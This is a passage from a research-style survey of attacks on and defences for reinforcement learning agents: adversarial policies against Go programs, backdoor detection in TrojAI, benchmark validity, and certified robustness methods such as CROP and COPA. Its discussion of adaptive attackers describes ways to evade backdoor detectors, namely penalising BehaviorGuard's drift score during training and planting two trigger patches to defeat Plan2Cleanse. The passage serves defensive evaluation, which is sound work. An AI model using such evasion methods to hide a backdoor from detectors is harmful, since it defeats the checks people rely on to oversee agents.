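These victims played well for simulated robots, but they were not superhuman. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) extended the attack to KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor Go player. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge a large group of stones arranged in a ring. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

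*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-based attack.

The Go results concern only one game, but they are enough to show that very strong average play doesn't guarantee robustness. They also show that a defence can stop known attacks and still fail against new ones. They don't establish that every strong agent has such a weakness.

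### The case for small suites

Small sets of games have advantages. TrojAI's organisers chose MiniGrid partly because they could plant backdoors there more easily than in Atari or MuJoCo. Simple tasks let them train hundreds of agents per round and invent new triggers, including some that depend on memory. The disagreement over SHINE would also have been harder to notice if every research group had used its own tasks.

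Much security research consists of existence proofs. If someone claims that a training method makes agents safe, one counterexample in Pong refutes the claim, and running the attack on 56 more games would add little. A small suite is also a sensible filter, because a defence that fails in Breakout probably isn't worth testing on a robot.

The main objection comes from research on benchmark validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers treat a few influential datasets as measures of general ability, although no limited collection of tasks can represent such a broad concept. "Robustness" and "safety" are equally broad. A Breakout score measures performance in that game under certain attacks, and anyone who uses it to measure safety has to justify doing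 so separately.

Competition for a high score can widen the gap. TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of separating clean from poisoned models. In one round, the submission with the best cross-entropy gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. Another submission by the same team had a worse cross-entropy but separated the models better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958. The organisers later made AUC the main measure.

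A small set of games is enough to show that an attack can work and to make early comparisons, but it can't support a claim that an agent is safe. An owner who relies on that claim needs to know how the agent behaves in conditions the games leave out.

### What a defensible safety claim would add

The claim that an agent is robust is too vague to test unless it defines a range of use. For a warehouse robot, the claim could list the floor surfaces, lighting, speeds, loads and sensor faults it covers, and specify what an attacker may change. The evaluator can then draw test conditions at random from that range, as the upper-bound formula requires. If the chosen attacks fail under all 299 randomly drawn conditions, they would succeed in at most 1% of the range, with 95% confidence. This result does not apply to conditions outside the range.

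**Adaptive attackers** know how the defence works and design the attack to defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows that their skill matters. It defeated 13 published defences for image classifiers, even though the original evaluations had tried to include adaptive attacks.

*BehaviorGuard* leaves such attackers to future work. Under its threat model, the attacker fully controls training, so an obvious test is to add the drift score to the training objective as a penalty. The agent would then learn the backdoor while keeping its action probabilities as close to normal as possible.

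For Atari, *Plan2Cleanse* divides the screen into 49 cells and looks for frames in which painting over exactly one cell changes the agent's action. An attacker could plant a backdoor that responds to either of two patches and then show both. Painting over one patch would leave the other active, so the action wouldn't change and the search might find nothing. This attack may not work, but a safety claim should include the result of trying it.

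**Certified bounds.** Like the interval bounds described earlier, *CROP* (2021) can certify that no observation attack within a stated limit will change the agent's action. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the observation and averages the action values. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. The agent's choice cannot change if the attacker moves the observation by less than

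r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

in straight-line distance. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.026. An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs, so an attacker who changes all of them equally could move each by only 0.026/√28,224, or about 0.00016. That is 4% of one grey level, and less than a sixth of the change that Huang and colleagues needed to halve an agent's score.

More noise means a larger σ but makes the screen harder to read, so the agent may play worse. The averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *CROP* can also certify a minimum total reward, but only over a limited number of steps.

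*COPA* (2022) certifies agents against poisoning when they learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Its simplest method divides the episodes into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and has the policies vote on every action. One poisoned episode can corrupt only one policy, so it can switch at most one vote on each action. If 34 of 50 policies vote for "left" and 10 for "right", "left" would still win by at least 23 to 21 after 11 poisoned episodes, but 12 could produce a tie.

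The method doesn't cover agents that learn by playing, because one altered step can influence everything they do and record afterwards. Using more groups limits the effect of each poisoned episode but leaves each policy with less data. The certificate proves only that poisoning did not change the result of the vote, and the policies could still vote for a bad action.

Another gap is that *COPA*'s certificates for ordinary screens don't cover the same screens with a backdoor trigger added, because each certificate is for the action at a particular observation. To certify the triggered screens too, the owner would have to know or guess the trigger.
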